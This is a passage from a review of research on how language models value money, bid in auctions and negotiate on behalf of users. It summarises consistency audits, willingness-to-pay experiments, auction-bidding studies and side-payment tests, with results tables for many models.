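- **The path check (P1)** goes from one offer to the other through a third. Suppose a medium-length flight is worth $270 and costs $190, for a gain of $80. Going from the fast flight to the medium one should give +$30, and going from the medium one to the slow one should give −$10. The sum is +$20, the same as the direct answer. The gain from the medium flight is added in one step and subtracted in the next, so it cancels out whatever it is.
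- **The value check (P2)** uses the item questions. If the model states values of $300 and $220, subtracting the listed prices gives gains of $50 and $70, and the difference is again +$20.

Now suppose the model states those two values but answers −$10 to the direct comparison. The two estimates of the difference in value are $30 apart, which is 15% of the average listed price. The ranking also reverses, with the slow flight ahead on the stated values and the fast one ahead on the direct comparison. Ford and colleagues count such a reversal only if both estimates differ from zero by more than sampling error.

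### Results for six models

The audit covers 43 items: 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms that differ only in star rating. For each of the three categories, the researchers wrote three short descriptions of a user, such as a traveler whose main priority is a low fare. This produced 300 questions, and they asked each of six models every question 15 times. They put each question in a separate prompt so that a model could not adjust one answer to match another.

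A joint test uses all the answers for one user description at once. It finds the item values that come closest to reproducing the model's average answers, then measures the remaining error. Because random variation alone would leave some error, the researchers simulated 2,000 data sets in which the fitted values were exactly right and only the random variation remained, and counted how often the simulated error was at least as large as the real one.

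All six models failed the test, five of them for all nine user descriptions and Qwen 3.6 for four. The table gives the error of the best fit as a percentage of the average listed price.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Path check fails | Value check fails | Value check reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
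| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen fails the checks least often, but its errors are no smaller than the other models'. Its answers vary more between calls, so a disagreement of a given size is harder to distinguish from chance. For an apartment hunter focused on low rent, the best-fitting values missed Qwen's answers by $67, and chance would produce a miss that large 38% of the time. The miss for Claude Opus 4.8 was $28, but its answers varied so little that chance would almost never produce a miss of that size.

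The hotel errors are much larger than the flight errors, partly because the fit has only three room values to match 23 average answers, compared with 19 flight values for 38 answers. Correcting for this would raise the flight errors by about 40% and the hotel errors by about 7%, so the hotel errors would still be far larger. The offers may matter more. Each room appears at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so the design includes a half-star room for $1,000 and a five-star room for $100. If a model infers quality from price, the value it assigns to the half-star room would change with the price.

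Large errors did not usually change the decision. The six models reversed 19 choices in the value check. Twelve of these reversals involved flights and only one involved hotels, where the offers were far apart in price. Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its choice in five of 18 flight comparisons.

The path check showed larger gaps when a comparison was split into more steps. In a small extra test with four paths, the researchers divided a single change, such as a longer travel time, into two to 16 steps. The average gap between the sum and the direct answer was 0.5–8.3% of the price with two steps, depending on the model, and 10.5–36.2% with 16. Rounding could produce this pattern. For example, if each step is worth $3 and the model rounds it to $5, the errors add up to $32 over 16 steps.

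### Are these failures income effects?

The audit assumes quasilinearity, so an agent with income effects would fail it even if it answered every question correctly. But ordinary income effects are too small to explain much of the disagreement. For example, a user with logarithmic utility and $10,000 might pay at most $300 for the fast flight and $220 for the slow one. This user's correct answer to the comparison question is +$19.59, only 41 cents below the quasilinear answer. If the user had $1,000 instead, the correct answer would be +$14.29, and the gap would be 2.9% of the average listed price.

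Income effects matter more when prices are higher. Suppose the user with $10,000 would pay at most $400 for a five-star room and $50 for a half-star one, and the listed prices are $1,000 and $100. The gap is then 4% of the average price. In the hotel comparisons, even after allowing for sampling error, the gap was at least 25% in 17% of cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75% for Qwen. An income effect would be that large only if the user were close to the limit of their budget.

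The form of the question is a more likely cause, because a comparison question gives the model two prices to start from and an item question gives it none. Ford and colleagues do not identify the cause, and their experiment couldn't detect an income effect directly because it never varied the user's wealth.

They also ran no human baseline. People's stated values change with the wording of a question too, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than the people they would represent. The models were also predicting what a described user would pay. A model could judge a stranger's budget poorly and still have stable values of its own, or the reverse.

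A mechanism designer could avoid some of the inconsistency by asking only one type of question. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, for example, needs only item values. Truthful reporting would still be the best strategy for an agent with those values, but the auction might select the wrong flight if the answers to comparison questions were closer to what the user wanted.

### Pain, waiting and walking

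Researchers can also infer values from choices, without asking the model for a number. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* A model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told it that its goal was to maximize points and that picking 3 would cause momentary pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. They ran each version 50 times on nine models. As with the price lists, they fitted a logistic curve to find the switch point, the pain intensity at which the model gave up the extra point half the time.

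When pain wasn't mentioned, all nine models picked 3 every time. When picking 3 came with pain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly still picked it if the pain was mild, and mostly gave up a point to avoid the pain if it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. When the researchers attached a pleasure reward to picking 2, GPT-4o switched to 2 as the pleasure grew, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet always picked 3.

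A switch point in this game measures how much stated pain offsets one point. The number of points never changed, so the game can't show whether a tenth point would be worth less than the first. The game also set the model's own reactions against an assigned payoff, so avoiding pain meant going against the stated goal. Keeling and colleagues do not treat the results as a test of sentience, since a model could have learned from text how people respond to pain.

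In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) used the same 50% rule to price a user's discomfort in euros. In each prompt, they told the model that it made all decisions for a user, then offered a payment in return for an inconvenience. The model answered yes or no. For each inconvenience, they varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, each a fixed percentage above the last, and repeated every question five times.

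| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Electric shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

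The models differed in more than how heavily they weighted money. If that were the only difference, one model's prices would all be the same multiple of another's, but GPT-4o priced the shock at 28 times an hour's wait, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced it at less than half.

Some models had no consistent price. Most refused money for at least one inconvenience set to zero, such as €1,000 for waiting no time, and when asked why, answered that the offer looked suspicious. DeepSeek and Llama sometimes accepted a payment but rejected a slightly larger one of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. An agent like this could lose a deal because the other side rounded its offer up. Reasoning before answering reduced or eliminated most of these oddities, and it also lowered every model's price for an hour's wait.

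The minimum payment Llama would accept for waiting was about €1, whether the wait was one hour or five. The minimum was also the same, €0.96, for appointments with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. Llama seems to have followed a rule of accepting any payment of about €1 or more. But when the researchers translated the prompt into Chinese, it refused even €1,000.

All six models are now old, and the prices come from decisions they made for a user about whom the prompt revealed almost nothing. A price for waiting may be low only because the model took literally the statement that the user had no other plans that day.

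### What a hotel room's features are worth

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated several values at once in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They gave models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, again on behalf of a user. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone and cancellation terms. They fitted a formula that adds up a weight for each feature. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one Hong Kong dollar gives the model's willingness to pay for that feature.

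| Feature | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | HK$264 | HK$116 | HK$511 | HK$771 |
| Club access | HK$849 | HK$1,349 | HK$1,874 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$439 | HK$712 | HK$1,616 | HK$122 |

The human figures come from a 2015 survey by Masiero and colleagues, and Reusens and colleagues use them only to give a sense of scale. People at that hotel valued the view most, whereas club access ranked highest for all three models.

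The formula gives every dollar of price the same weight, so it assumes quasilinearity and can't test for income effects. It does show how well one set of dollar values can describe a model's choices when the form of the question never changes. The fit was good for Gemini, at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and lower for GPT-4o (0.80) and Llama (0.63). The researchers left out four smaller models because their choices depended too much on the order of the options or implied a preference for higher prices.

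The values depended on how the prompt described the amenities. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of club access cut its value almost in half for all three models. Adding two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the harbor view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A hotel could therefore raise what an agent will pay by writing a longer description.

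Information about the user had an even larger effect. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheaper room. When the user's company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable, Gemini's estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562. This means price had almost no influence on the choice, which is reasonable for a user who isn't paying. The figure shouldn't be taken literally, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600.

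### Do the values depend on income?

The student and the business traveler differ in who pays as well as in how much money they have. Two other studies varied income more directly and report the income elasticity of willingness to pay, which is roughly the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1%. This elasticity is 0 for a quasilinear agent and 1 for the logarithmic agent that pays 9.5% of its wealth for an item.

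Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, told GPT-4o that it was a driver with a given wage, age, sex and education. The model ranked 13 routes that differed in cost, travel time and whether trucks were on the road. Its rankings implied that an hour of travel time was worth $6.74 to a driver earning $15 an hour and $8.77 to one earning $50. The elasticity of the value of time with respect to the wage was about 0.2, lower than researchers usually find in people.

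This doesn't isolate an income effect, because someone who earns $50 an hour may value time more if an hour saved could be an hour worked, even if a dollar were worth the same to everyone. The costs on offer also influenced the model far more than the wage did. By the study's regressions, a college-educated woman in her twenties who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip valued an hour at about $8 when the routes were cheapest and about $43 when they were most expensive, although the travel times were the same. Estimates for people also rise with the costs on offer, but a seller could easily exploit an agent whose valuation follows prices this closely.

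Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, had six models advise a family of four on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes. The family's income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000, and the policy would raise its taxes by $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. They asked each question ten times and defined willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

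Willingness to pay never fell as income rose in any of the 69 comparisons that could be scored. Many of the values for the richest family were above the $3,000 limit, so their exact size is unknown. For the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the income elasticity of willingness to pay between the two lower incomes was 1.0–2.2. At those rates, a family with slightly more than twice the income would pay two to five times as much. Surveys of people usually find an elasticity well below 1. The two models also recommended paying about four and six times as much as people in a similar survey said they would.

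These income effects are large, but they belong to the family, so they count in the models' favor even if the models exaggerated them. Still, a mechanism designer can't assume quasilinearity just because the bidders are language models. If the models bid for households and the stakes are a noticeable share of household income, the bids will depend on how rich each household is.

The study also confirms that yes-or-no questions and requests for a number can produce very different values. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 trials with the $75,000 family, including those with a tax of $3,000. When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax for a family with $100,000, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Letting it reason first multiplied its answers by 2.8.

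### Buying and selling prices

An income effect like the logarithmic agent's makes an item's selling price slightly higher than its buying price. People usually show a much larger gap in the same direction. Economists call this the endowment effect and generally attribute it to ownership itself.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the opposite in language models. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, gave lower selling prices than buying prices, on average, for the same everyday objects. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern, and changing the task description didn't reverse it.

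An income effect could produce this result only if the models valued the objects less as they became richer, which is unlikely for ordinary goods. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair or generous prices when they sell. If a model would pay $12 for a mug and sell it for $10, a trader could sell it the mug, buy it back and keep $2 each time.

### How to test for income effects

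None of these experiments gives a model money and asks what it would pay for a certain outcome at different levels of wealth. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a related procedure, in which a model divides an income between several goods while the researcher varies the income and the prices. A consistency score measures how closely the choices fit a single utility function. The score alone wouldn't detect income effects, because an agent with logarithmic utility is perfectly consistent even though its purchases change with income. To detect them, the researcher would also have to let the model keep unspent money and check whether a larger income changes what it buys.

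A simpler test would offer one item at a range of prices, with one price per prompt, and tell the model that it has $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The price at which the model stops buying is its willingness to pay. A quasilinear agent would have the same willingness to pay at every budget. If the elasticity of willingness to pay with respect to the budget were 0.1, each tenfold increase in the budget would raise willingness to pay by 26%, and an elasticity of 0.05 would raise it by 12%. Because the question keeps the same form, a model that overstates its values by the same percentage at every budget would still give the right elasticity.

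Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- **Unspent money must be worth something.** If the model loses whatever it doesn't spend, even a quasilinear agent should offer its whole budget, and the data would show an elasticity of 1.
- **A large number in the prompt may raise the answer by itself.** A control version could mention the same $10,000 as belonging to someone else. Any increase there would be an effect of the number, not of wealth.
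- **Past spending should matter only through the money left.** A model that starts with $1,000 should pay the same as one that starts with $1,500 and has already spent $500 on something unrelated.

Selling prices would be a further check. The logarithmic agent with $100 pays at most $9.52 for the item, but if it has both $100 and the item, it sells for no less than $10.52. If it instead has $110.52 and no item, the most it will pay is also $10.52. The last two prices match for any agent that cares only about what it ends up with, because in both cases it is choosing between $100 plus the item and $110.52 without it. If giving the buyer the extra $10.52 closes the gap between buying and selling prices, the gap was an income effect. If the gap remains, the model is responding to ownership or to the wording of the question.

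Researchers should run the test separately for assigned payoffs, for purchases on behalf of a described household and for the model's own money. Only the test with the model's own money, run without instructions about how to value it, would reveal the income effects in the model's default preferences.

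## Auctions, negotiations and side payments with assigned payoffs

In most experiments on auctions and bargaining, researchers assign the model's payoffs. For example, they tell the model that an item is worth $30 to it and that its goal is to maximize profit, which is value minus price. The results therefore show whether the model acts on an assigned quasilinear objective, not whether its own preferences are quasilinear.

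Testing how models bid with assigned payoffs is useful because a company that deploys a bidding agent will usually give it such an objective. Mistakes are also informative. Maximizing expected profit requires risk-neutral bidding, so if a model instructed to do this bids too cautiously, either its default risk attitude is overriding the instruction or it has misunderstood the rules. Some auctions can distinguish between these explanations.

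### Bids in second-price auctions

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had five models bid against copies of themselves in groups of three. They told each bidder in the prompt that its "top priority" was to maximize its expected profit. Each bidder had its own value for the item, drawn at random between $0 and $49, and could bid only once. The figures here come from the September 2026 version of the paper.

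In a second-price auction, a bidder that knows its value does best to bid that value, whatever its attitude to risk. If its value is $30, a bid of $27 loses to a rival bid of $28 and misses a $2 profit, while a bid of $33 beats a rival bid of $32 but pays $2 more than the item is worth to the bidder. A bid above or below value therefore suggests that the bidder misunderstood the auction, not that it is risk seeking or risk averse.

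The table shows the average gap between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. For the second-price auction, 10% is about $2.45. The results for GPT-4o come from 270 second-price and 285 first-price bids, and those for each other model come from 87 to 90. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from published statistics, so they are approximate.

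| Bidder | Second-price: average gap | Second-price: bids within 2% of value | Second-price: share of other bids that are too low | First-price: average gap | First-price: share of wrong bids that are too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 99% | 100% (one bid) | 0.1% | no wrong bids |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 74% | 100% | 27.1% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 31% | 81% | 27.6% | 86% |
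| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 27% | 33% | 24.1% | 98% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 54.9% | 4% | 94% | 38.2% | 18% |
| People | 5.6% | 27% | 8% | 24.8% | 68% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five trained to reason at length, bid almost perfectly. The others often made mistakes, usually by bidding too little, whereas people usually bid too much. GPT-4o's average gap was 14.8% at a temperature of 0.1, 8.7% at 0.5 and 12.9% at 1.0.

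### First-price bids and risk aversion

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit, so the best bid depends on the bidder's attitude to risk. If two rivals each bid a fixed share of their values (at least two-thirds), the chance of beating both with a bid of b is proportional to b². A risk-neutral bidder with value v then maximizes b²(v − b) by bidding two-thirds of v. This result doesn't depend on the exact share, so the bidder shouldn't raise its bid just because its rivals bid aggressively.

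In a first-price auction, a risk-averse bidder should bid more than a risk-neutral one, giving up some profit to reduce the chance of losing. If the bidder has a constant relative risk aversion coefficient of r (below 1) and no other money, it maximizes b²(v − b)^(1−r), and its best bid is 2v/(3 − r). With r = 0.5, it bids 80% of its value. Economists have long considered risk aversion as an explanation for people's high bids in these auctions.

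In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that GPT-4o's first-price bids averaged 82% of its value. If risk aversion explained these bids, they would imply a coefficient of about 0.56, but comparison with the second-price and third-price auctions they also ran makes that explanation implausible.

| Bidder | First-price bid / value | Second-price bid / value | Third-price bid / value |
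|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral prediction, three bidders | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

GPT-4o's averages come from about 3,600 to 3,700 bids per auction type, made under a variety of prompts. The other models' averages come from 150 to 330 bids per auction type. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, so bidding above value is usually profitable. Risk aversion can justify bidding less than twice the value, but never less than the value itself.

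Each of the four models bid roughly the same share of its value under every payment rule. GPT-4o, Gemini and Gemma bid somewhat below value, and Claude bid close to it. These bids are too high in a first-price auction and too low in a third-price one. A habit of bidding a roughly fixed share of value explains both mistakes, while risk aversion explains only the first. The models' written plans support this interpretation. In one second-price auction, GPT-4o wrote, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win."

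The cost of this habit depends on the auction. If rivals bid the risk-neutral amount, a first-price bid of 82% of value gives up about 18% of the expected profit. A second-price bid of 88% of value gives up about 4% if rivals bid their true values. The seller may lose more than the bidder. If every bidder in a second-price auction bids 12% below its value, the item still goes to whoever values it most, but the price falls by 12%.

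In contrast, GPT-5-mini's first-price bids are strong evidence that it can carry out a risk-neutral objective. Even a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.1 would have raised its bids by 3.4%, but their average gap from the risk-neutral bid was 0.08%. The bids aren't evidence of its default attitude to risk, because the instruction ruled out risk aversion and the formula for the best bid is standard in auction textbooks.

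### When the value is uncertain

Good bidding in these auctions doesn't carry over to harder ones. Shah and colleagues also tested common-value auctions, in which the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of its value. The winner is usually the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, so a bidder who doesn't correct for this tends to overpay, a problem known as the winner's curse.

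GPT-5-mini's average gap was 30% in common-value first-price auctions and 15% in second-price ones, each from only 30 observations. In first-price auctions with four GPT-4o bidders, the winner lost $2.54 on average. With seven bidders, the average loss was $5.55 and no winner made a profit.

The models may have overlooked that winning suggests they overestimated the item's value, which is a simpler explanation for their bids than risk-seeking. A researcher who saw only the bids might mistake this error for risk-seeking. The difference matters for mechanism design, because changing how an agent is paid or insured won't correct a statistical mistake.

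### Presentation and instructions about risk

If bidding errors come from misunderstanding, a clearer presentation should reduce them. Zhu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 (27B). They replaced the sealed bid with an ascending clock, in which the price rises in steps and each bidder chooses at each step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. The payment rule is the same as in a second-price auction, but each decision is easier because a bidder only has to compare the current price with its value.

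The average bid moved closer to value for all four models. Gemma's went from $5.30 below value to $0.30 below, GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50 below, Gemini's from $1.60 to $1.20 below, and Claude's from $0.50 to $0.10 below. The assigned payoff was the same in both formats, so a change in preferences is unlikely to explain the shift.

Extra text also helped the models that submitted sealed bids. Explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, reduced the average absolute error from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. Both reductions fall just short of statistical significance after correction for all 20 prompt changes in the study. Asking the models to predict their rivals' behavior made bids worse, raising the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

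Zhu and colleagues then told the models what attitude to risk to adopt. In the risk-averse prompt, the bidder would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, a risk premium of 20%. For an agent with no other money, this implies a risk-aversion coefficient of about 0.24. Such an agent should bid 72% of its value in a three-bidder first-price auction, slightly more than a risk-neutral agent would. In a second-price auction, it should bid exactly its value.

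In the second-price auctions, however, the risk-averse prompt lowered the models' average bid from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below, and the absolute error grew for all four models. The risk-neutral prompt brought the average to $1.82 below value. The risk-seeking prompt led Claude to bid $8.40 above its value on average but affected the others much less.

The models seem to have treated "risk averse" as a reason to bid low and, in Claude's case, "risk seeking" as a reason to bid high. A user who tells a bidding agent their real attitude to risk could therefore get worse bids, even in an auction where that attitude is irrelevant.

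Four newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were off by only $0.03 on average under the standard description, which leaves little room for improvement. Zhu and colleagues also described the same rule differently, with the highest rival bid setting a "price to win" that the winner pays. Under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

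Sonnet misread the payment rule in 145 of its plans, most of which followed the new wording, and correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead. That bid is two-thirds of value, which produces an error of about $8.20 when values average $24.50, close to the error observed. A capable model can therefore act precisely on its assigned payoff and still bid badly if it misreads the payment rule.

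### A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two Meta models in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. With one item for sale, this is the same as a second-price auction. The three bidders had values of 40, 65 and 90, so the efficient outcome was for the bidder with the value of 90 to win and pay 65.

Each model took part in 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 (8B) bid exactly 90 only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item went to the right bidder in all 60 trials.

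Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that agents will not necessarily be truthful just because a mechanism makes honesty the best strategy. One of the two models didn't follow that strategy, and they point out that anyone monitoring only who won would have missed the difference.

Perfect efficiency in this auction did not require accurate bids. If the other two bidders were truthful, the third could bid anything above 65 and still win at the same price, so it could understate its value by more than a quarter without affecting the result. If the values had been 85 and 90, bids as inaccurate as Llama 3.1's would sometimes have given the item to the wrong bidder. Thirty repetitions with the same values are also much weaker evidence than 30 different auctions.

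### Deals at a loss

Negotiation tests whether agents can keep to their own price limits under pressure. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller exchange messages and binding offers for one item. The buyer's payoff is its private maximum price minus the agreed price, and the seller's is the agreed price minus its private minimum. Both get zero if there is no deal. If the buyer's maximum is $80 and the seller's minimum is $60, any price between those amounts benefits both. If the maximum is $60 and the minimum is $80, no price benefits both, so they should walk away.

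Bergemann and colleagues report that frontier models sometimes accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. The game formally assigns a payoff of minus infinity to any price beyond an agent's limit, so an agent that followed its assigned payoff would never accept one. The researchers attribute these failures to training that rewards fluent and agreeable text.

Mechanisms with voluntary participation rely on agents to refuse any deal that leaves them worse off, so agents that accept losses are a serious problem. Such an agent is failing to use the utility function in its prompt, not revealing an unusual utility function for money, and a persistent counterparty could exploit that failure.

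The researchers also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. The most successful model opened with aggressive offers and then made measured concessions. It had the largest share of the available gains and the highest rate of completed deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures when it was the buyer. Every model had the same kind of assigned payoff, so these differences reflect skill and habit.

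Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3 (8B) and Qwen3 (14B), in two stages to see whether training could improve negotiation. First, the models learned to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Then reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the gains.

The researchers trace this trade-off to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. They recommend an explicit penalty for deals made at a loss. The result also shows that the payoff assigned in the prompt doesn't fully determine behavior, since the same model with the same payoff can hold out for better terms or rush to close, depending on how it was trained.

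Albayaydh and Zhao found a different kind of loss in negotiations without money. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had these values reversed. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the maximum.

Llama 3.1 (8B) and Llama 4 Scout mostly reached deals. When they negotiated freely, those deals achieved 75% and 76% of the maximum available value, respectively, hardly better than an even split. A fixed format for offers raised Scout's result to about 83% but made little difference to Llama 3.1's. Side payments can't recover the remaining value unless the agents first find the better division.

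### Side payments in GT-HarmBench

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested offers of side payments more directly in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes stories. Each story is based on a game in which two players choose between two actions. In one story, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development while a rival state makes the same decision. The model recommends an action for each side, so it is choosing on behalf of others.

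Of the stories, 490 are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated. Another 379 are games of Chicken, in which the worst outcome occurs if neither side gives way. In the 317 Stag Hunts, cooperating is the better choice only if the other side also cooperates. The remaining stories are 321 coordination problems of two kinds and 28 games without conflict.

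In the side-payment condition, the researchers added text to the prompt describing transfers of money between the players that depend on their actions. They used this condition in all six types of game. As a made-up example, suppose two states each get 5 points if both limit their weapons and 1 point if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 8 points and the other gets −5. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

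If a state that accelerates alone must pay 7 points to the other state, it ends up with 1 point instead of 8, and the state that limited its weapons ends up with 2 instead of −5. Limiting is then the better choice whatever the other state does. This calculation assumes that money can offset a military disadvantage point for point. That is the quasilinear assumption, and it is hard to defend in this setting.

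Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on six models, each in four styles of wording, and measured how often the players chose the outcome with the highest total payoff. Without any intervention, they did so 62% of the time. The interventions were side payments, nonbinding messages between the players, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. All five raised the rate. Binding contracts had the smallest effect, at three percentage points, and the mediator had the largest, at 31.

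Side payments also reduced, by five percentage points, the share of choices that matched a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own action. A successful payment should cause this reduction in a Prisoner's Dilemma if researchers calculate the equilibrium from the original payoffs, because the payment makes cooperation worthwhile.

The results are only weak evidence that models value the money. A prompt that describes payments for cooperation also signals that cooperation is the desired answer, and the mediator's success suggests that models readily follow such signals. The published comparisons vary the type of intervention and its wording, so they don't show how choices change with the size of the payment. A quasilinear agent would cooperate only if the payment reached a predictable amount.

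Adding text about an agreement can also make outcomes worse. In games of Chicken, messages and contracts often indicated that the other player would give way, and many models then did not do so themselves. The share of games that ended in the worst outcome rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made models choose the best joint outcome less often in Prisoner's Dilemmas and games of Chicken, by about 11 percentage points on average. When given only the numbers, without the stories, models chose the self-interested action in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Models therefore come closest to maximizing their own assigned payoff in abstract games, while in realistic settings they also give weight to what happens to others.

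### How much agents care about a partner's payoff

Concern for others is a problem for payment mechanisms even if an agent's utility for money is linear. In the earlier shipping example, a VCG mechanism charged the first company $40 for choosing the early date, the amount that date cost the second company. Suppose the early date is worth $45 to the first company. A self-interested agent would report $45, pay the charge and gain $5. But an agent that also counted 21% of its partner's $40 loss would subtract $8.40 from that gain and prefer the late date, so it would understate the early date's value.

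The 21% figure comes from *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a study of joint risky decisions. Agents chose among nine locations in a foraging game, where locations further along offered larger rewards but a higher risk of capture by a predator. Each agent played 120 trials alone, then 60 with a partner. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result equally.

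The researchers fitted a formula in which a player's utility is their own outcome plus a weight times their partner's. The average weight was 0.21 for the 800 agents, compared with 0.34 for 764 people who had played the same game. The estimated weight was zero or negative for 42% of the agents. The formula described behavior better than two alternatives for 53% of agents and 68% of people.

Both partners always received the same payoff in the joint trials, so w mainly reflects how far the agent adjusted to a partner who wanted to take more or less risk. It doesn't measure how much reward an agent would give up to help its partner. Applying w to the shipping example therefore illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't predict what an agent would do there.

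Among agents, the cautious partner moved further toward the bold one than the bold one moved toward the cautious one, whereas among people the bold partner moved further. People also responded to their partner's most recent move, but the agents showed no detectable response to it.

All 800 agents were copies of one model, Llama 3.3 (70B), with a risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking persona written into the prompt. Without a persona, the copies varied in risk attitude only about half as much as people do. The personas made it possible to study disagreement between partners, but they may have made the agents keep more rigidly to their assigned attitudes, which would lower the estimated weight.

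## Whether rewards offered to a model matter to it

A payment will change what a model does only if the model prefers more money to less and that preference outweighs its other preferences.

Gambles over money can't show how much an agent values money relative to other things. Suppose an agent's utility is v + λm, where v is the value of the outcome to the agent, m is the money it receives and λ is the weight it puts on each dollar. This agent is risk neutral with no income effects, and its certainty equivalents are the same whether λ is 1 or 0.001. But if an agreement lowers v by 40, the agent needs $40 in compensation when λ is 1 and $40,000 when λ is 0.001. If λ is zero, no payment is enough. To learn about λ, researchers have to tie rewards to other behavior, such as how well the model does its work or whether it accepts a penalty.

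### Promised outcomes and the quality of writing

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. To rank the outcomes, they used Thurstonian utilities fitted to seven models' choices. These utilities predicted held-out choices well, and saving more members of a nationality, religion or species almost always ranked above saving fewer.

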